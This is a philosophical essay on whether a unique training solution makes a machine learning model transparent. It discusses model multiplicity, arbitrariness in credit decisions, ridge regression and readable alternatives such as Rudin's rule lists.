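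Most philosophers write about the finished model, and few have addressed this question directly. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), for example, applies Creel's kinds of transparency to deep networks and locates the opacity in the function they learn. Stein and Raidl come closest in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), where they ask why training itself is hard to understand. They cite Lipton's paragraph, but read it as a point about poorly understood optimisation methods and leave uniqueness aside. Anyone defending the name "algorithmic transparency" therefore has to borrow arguments from related debates.

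### The case for the name

One argument appeals to prediction:

1. Anyone who can tell how a system will turn out after retraining understands something about how it works.
2. If the training objective has one solution and training reaches it, people can tell how the system will turn out.
3. So a proof of uniqueness gives them some understanding of the system.

The second premise is too strong. Before the new data arrive, the proof shows only that there will be one answer, which may be far from the old one. To predict more, people need something like the formula for ridge regression, which shows, for example, that doubling every target doubles every weight.

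Once the data are in, however, uniqueness gives an auditor a remarkably cheap check. Suppose a bank hands over its data, its objective and its final weights w. If the objective is μ-strongly convex, the distance from w to the only solution is at most

‖gradient at w‖ / μ

The auditor computes one gradient and doesn't need the seed, the bank's hardware or its training program. With an averaged convex loss and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights, the strong convexity constant μ is at least 0.2, so a gradient of length 0.001 puts the weights within 0.005 of the solution, and the bank can't have tampered with them by more than that. This check is probably the best reason to call a model with a unique solution transparent, because it lets an outsider confirm that the declared data and objective account for the model. For an ordinary neural network, a small gradient shows only that training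 has settled at some point, which is why auditors of Open-1B have to replay its training steps.

Another argument starts from the work people put into understanding a model:

1. People explain and audit one trained model at a time.
2. Organisations retrain their models, so the model in use may no longer be the one that somebody examined.
3. If retraining gives the same function, the explanation and the audit stay true.
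4. So without that agreement, transparency expires at every update.

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant to bring her debts below 30 per cent of her income. She spends a year doing so, but the lender has since retrained its model, and the new model refuses her because her credit history is too short. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of research on equally accurate models, warns that updating a model can invalidate such advice and waste the person's effort.

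Even models that make the same predictions can rely on different evidence, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) counts as a separate kind of multiplicity. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) cite an example of two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction on every data point. The explanation of one model's decisions pointed to gender, while the explanation of the other's pointed to income and tax payments.

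This argument requires different training data to produce the same function, which Lipton's sense of algorithmic transparency does not guarantee. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which an invisible change to a single training image reversed 16 of 30 test predictions. The argument also assumes that somebody understood the earlier model, since getting the same model again doesn't help if nobody could explain it the first time.

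### Decisions that depend on the seed

The remaining argument concerns the people whom a system judges:

1. An institution owes people a reason for a decision that harms them.
2. If another seed would have reversed the decision, part of the explanation is the seed, which has nothing to do with them.
3. A unique solution removes the seed from the explanation.

Black and colleagues explain that accuracy used to seem a sufficient reason for choosing a model, because people assumed that only one model could be the most accurate. If several are equally accurate, a refused applicant can ask why the lender didn't use one that would have approved her. They quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who saw a sign of arbitrary assessment in a study of 500,000 credit files. The scores from the three American credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points in 29 per cent of cases.

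Black and colleagues report that Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider arbitrariness a problem only when one algorithm shuts a person out everywhere, as when all lenders use it. One can argue in defence of this view that a lender that picks its model carelessly may lose money, but borrowers have no general claim that lenders should pursue profit efficiently. A lender that refuses an applicant because of her race does wrong her, but the wrong is discrimination, and it would be just as bad if the lender had chosen its model with great care.

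Black and colleagues reply that American credit law seems to guard against careless decisions whether or not the borrower can borrow elsewhere. This is evidence of what legislators wanted, but it doesn't settle whether the applicant has a moral complaint.

If Creel and Hellman are right, uniqueness can even make things worse for applicants. Suppose an applicant tries five lenders, and 70 per cent of the near-best models would refuse her. If each lender draws its model independently, all five refuse her about 17 per cent of the time. If all five train on the same data and reach the same unique solution, and that solution refuses her, then every lender refuses her. *Systemizing Multiplicity* accepts some arbitrariness in hiring for this reason, because people usually apply to several employers.

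How much the choice of model matters depends partly on how predictable the outcomes are, and Black and colleagues prove a bound. Let R be the error rate of the best possible rule, and suppose all the candidate models have the same error rate, L. Suppose also that for every applicant the chance of default differs from 50 per cent by more than c. Then two randomly chosen candidates disagree, on average, about at most

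(L − R)/c

of the applicants. Each time a model departs from the best rule, it adds more than 2c to its chance of error on that applicant. A model with only L − R to spare can therefore depart from the rule for at most (L − R)/2c of applicants, and two such models can disagree on at most twice that share. If c is 0.2 and the models are within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy, they disagree on at most 5 per cent of applicants. For people whose prospects really are close to even, c is nearly zero and the bound is useless. A lender also rarely knows R.

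Arbitrary decisions may wrong people, but arbitrariness is a different fault from opacity. A housing office that draws names from a drum in public decides by chance but hides nothing, while a bank may have excellent reasons for a formula it keeps secret. Black and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if nobody thought about it, perhaps because nobody noticed there was a choice, and random if somebody deliberately left it to chance.

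One proposal is that developers document what a model must do besides being accurate, their reasons for those requirements, and how they will choose among the models that meet them. For a government agency, which has to be consistent, the proposal suggests a majority vote of those models. For frequent, low-stakes decisions such as which advertisement to show, the system could pick a model at random each time. In hiring or lending, each company could pick one model at random and apply it to everyone. The documented reasons would justify the decision, and a developer can supply them even if the learned solution is not unique.

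### Unique results that nobody understands

A learning algorithm's solution can be unique and reproducible without being transparent. Suppose an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same network with a million random weights. The result of training is predictable, but nobody can follow how the network decides. An algorithm that always returns a model that approves everyone would be a weaker counterexample. Although useless, that model is transparent, because we know exactly what it will do and why.

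A defender of Lipton's sense can reply that only algorithms that learn should count. Impagliazzo and colleagues observe that what a replicable algorithm learns usually doesn't depend on the particular sample. If the algorithm is also accurate, its output must still fit the population the sample came from, which the fixed network does only by luck. But this reply excludes the fixed network by adding accuracy to the definition, and accuracy doesn't make a model understandable either.

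Ridge regression on a million features has exactly one solution, but the model it learns is too large for a person to read. This is consistent with Lipton, who never offered algorithmic transparency as a substitute for being able to read the model. Lipton denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that one with enough inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

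The million weights are fairly readable, because each one gives the exact effect of its feature on every applicant's score. But this follows from the model being linear, not from its solution being unique, since least squares with many tied solutions produces weights of the same kind. Conversely, a small extra penalty gave Mishkin and Pilanci's convex version of a ReLU network a single solution but did not make the network easier to read.

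On a deterministic system, fixing the random seed makes any procedure give the same result each time, even one that picks a model at random. Lipton's definition requires a proof about the solution, so fixing a seed, which only determines the result of one run, doesn't satisfy it. However, *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (2022) lists reproducibility as one route to transparency and Lipton's interpretability as another.

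Stein and Raidl give a reason for doubt. Researchers who have the code, the settings and the data already possess a complete and exact description of the training. What they lack is pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will lead to without doing the whole calculation. Stein and Raidl illustrate the difficulty with a rule that biologists use to model populations:

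next x = 4x(1 − x)

Anybody can read this rule, and in exact arithmetic it gives the same sequence every time from the same starting value. The tenth value is 0.530 if the sequence starts from 0.51, and 0.996 if it starts from 0.52. Few people could guess either figure without working through the ten steps.

Replaying a training run confirms one result but doesn't help anybody predict the next. It does help researchers study training, because they can stop the run, change one thing and see what happens. They still have to do those experiments to understand how training works.

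### What the developer chose beforehand

A solution is unique only after somebody has settled the features, the objective and the penalty. The bank with identical columns for home ownership and insurance obtained a single solution by penalising squared weights. Its choice of penalty also settled how a homeowner without insurance would score:

| Penalty | Only solution (home, insurance) | Score of a homeowner without insurance |
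|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on both squared weights | (0.952, 0.952) | 0.952 |
| 1 on both | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.667 |
| 0.1 on home, 0.3 on insurance | (1.395, 0.465) | 1.395 |

If the bank approves applicants who score at least 1, only the last version approves this applicant. The past data contain no such person and don't support any of these answers over the others.

A developer can make any of the tied models the only solution by adding the penalty ‖w − w₀‖² to the original objective, where w₀ is the chosen model. The original objective and the penalty are both at their lowest at w₀, and the penalty is higher everywhere else, so w₀ becomes the unique minimum. A proof of uniqueness is therefore not evidence that the data alone determined the model.

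In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) examines some philosophers' related argument that learning algorithms must embody values because data alone never settle which rule to learn. Sterkenburg finds some versions of this argument too hasty, since designers can have good epistemic (truth-related) reasons for their methods, but agrees that putting those reasons into practice involves other value judgements.

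The best defence of uniqueness here is that a developer can justify a penalty. The bank might have a reason to trust home ownership more than insurance, but nobody can give a reason for preferring seed 42 to seed 43. Replacing the seed with a penalty therefore replaces a random choice with a deliberate one, which the developer has to answer for if they disclose it.

An unqualified claim that a learned solution is unique can discourage people from looking for alternatives. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that machine learning finds the one solution to a prediction problem. This assumption leads people to expect that any less discriminatory model must be less accurate, when an equally accurate one may exist.

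### Readable models with many rivals

People can also understand a model that is far from unique. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 pieces of information. A judge who reads the list can see at once that it leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

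Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that the abundance of near-best models makes readable ones easier to find. They trained several kinds of model on FICO loan data. The last three columns of the table show how much a model's loss rises when one feature's values are scrambled, which measures how much the model relies on that feature.

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit enquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
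|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundary | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than their margins of error, but the models rely on different features. A decision tree with only seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, also reached about 72 per cent accuracy.

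Rudin and colleagues explain why such a tree is likely to exist. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. If we fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the set of near-best models, each ball contains a different simple model. The more balls fit, the more simple models the set must contain.

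They attribute the abundance of near-best models to noise. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the training data, so developers choose simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those are close to the best. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) adds that this statistical multiplicity would vanish with unlimited data, while multiplicity from non-convex objectives can persist.

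The argument suits noisy tabular data, such as loan and reoffending records, which Rudin and colleagues mainly have in mind. It gives much less reason to expect a readable substitute for a language model. Rudin and colleagues also point out that the set of near-best models can be tiny if a complicated rule determines the labels without noise.

Someone who reads the chosen tree knows how it decides but may not know why the developer preferred it to the alternatives. For some kinds of model, software can now show those alternatives. One program found the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data, and another displays them for comparison. A developer who publishes such a list and the reasons for the final choice tells people a good deal about what training could have returned, even without proving that the solution is unique.

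Black and colleagues warn that a developer who can choose among many good models could look for one whose internals seem harmless but whose predictions still discriminate. Jain, Wang and colleagues, in *Allocation Multiplicity*, question whether having many good models brings the benefits that others expect, such as fairer decisions, since all the near-best models might misjudge the same people.

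### Knowing the spread of results

A developer who can't get the same model each time may still know how the models vary, which is enough for some purposes. Jordan estimated that an image network's accuracy on unlimited similar data hardly depends on the seed, so a company that cares only about its overall error rate could retrain such a network with confidence. For some infinitely wide networks, theorists can prove how outputs are distributed across seeds. This comes close to what Lipton asks for, but the proof covers a distribution rather than a single solution.

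But once a company has deployed one of the models, the distribution is a poor guide to how that model behaves. Feng and colleagues' models, for example, differed so much in how often they admitted failure that anyone who depends on one needs to test that particular model.

The spread helps an applicant only if it affects the decision, for example because the lender takes a majority vote of the models or sends close cases to a person. Breiman proposed combining many good models to resolve the ambiguity. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that the same ambiguity may recur, since many different combinations may fit the data equally well.

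The objection is weaker if the developer fixes the training procedure and varies only the seed. The share of runs that would refuse an applicant is then a single number, which the developer can estimate as precisely as the budget allows. If the true share is 70 per cent, 100 runs give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and 1,000 runs give 1.4. But the developer still has to choose the procedure, and the objection applies to that choice as strongly as before.

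Cost is a serious obstacle. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) considers it unreasonable to expect companies to train many copies of a model for an audit, and suggests that a model's own uncertainty might be a cheaper guide. Stein and Raidl write that studying training through repeated experiments brings the usual statistical problems, including experiments that favour the result researchers hope for and tests whose assumptions rarely hold.

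When the aim is to learn about the world, the spread of near-best models can be more informative than a unique model. A scientist who wants to know whether a gene matters for a disease could be misled by one model that happens to ignore it. A penalty that forces a unique solution would hide the disagreement among models. Rudin and colleagues describe a method that measures a feature's importance across all the near-best models and across resampled versions of the data, which gives steadier answers than a single model does.

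### Which name fits

*Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (2022) notes that writers use "transparency" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for what people know about it. A complicated objective might have exactly one best solution without anyone knowing it, and its training would then be no easier to understand. People learn something only from a proof of uniqueness, and only if they can follow it or trust someone who can. They then know where training ends and, if the objective is strongly convex, can also check that it got there. This is knowledge of how the system works, so Lipton was entitled to call it a kind of transparency, though a narrow one.

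Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Stein and Raidl report Søgaard's definition of the kind that concerns training, which is that experts can't tell by inspection how the data led to the weights. A proof of uniqueness alone doesn't remove that opacity. The ridge formula largely does, because it gives the weights as a sum with one term for each example.

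It is riskier to treat uniqueness as evidence that the finished model is understandable. The two often go together because many methods with uniqueness proofs are linear, and linear models with few inputs are easy to read. But an assessor can check whether people can read the model by examining it directly.

Agreement between runs, without a proof, is better called "reliability" than "transparency". If two examiners give an essay the same mark, we call the marking consistent, but we would still want to see their comments before calling it transparent. Likewise, a deterministic run, a replicable algorithm or a low rate of disagreement is valuable but doesn't make a system transparent. The choice of word matters because a refused applicant who hears that the bank's system is "algorithmically transparent" will expect to learn why it refused her, and these properties don't explain that.

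### People lack the property too

Lipton remarks that humans have none of these forms of transparency. Nobody can prove, for example, that two law students who attend the same lectures will become judges who pass the same sentences. Lipton also doubts that people's explanations of their decisions reveal how their brains reached them, although such explanations can still be useful. We still let people judge loan applications and criminal cases, so the lack of a unique solution can't by itself disqualify a machine from making such decisions.

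But we rely on judges partly because they have to give reasons that others can challenge and because a higher court can overrule them, not because we understand how their education shaped them. A quirk in a widely used model also affects everyone it assesses, whereas one judge's quirks affect only that judge's cases. The comparison with people therefore favours the machine only if its decisions are as open to challenge as theirs.

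In practice, a bank can also train a small credit model twenty times and count how often the resulting models disagree. Nobody can repeat a judge's legal education to make the same comparison, so the bank has much less excuse for not knowing the answer.
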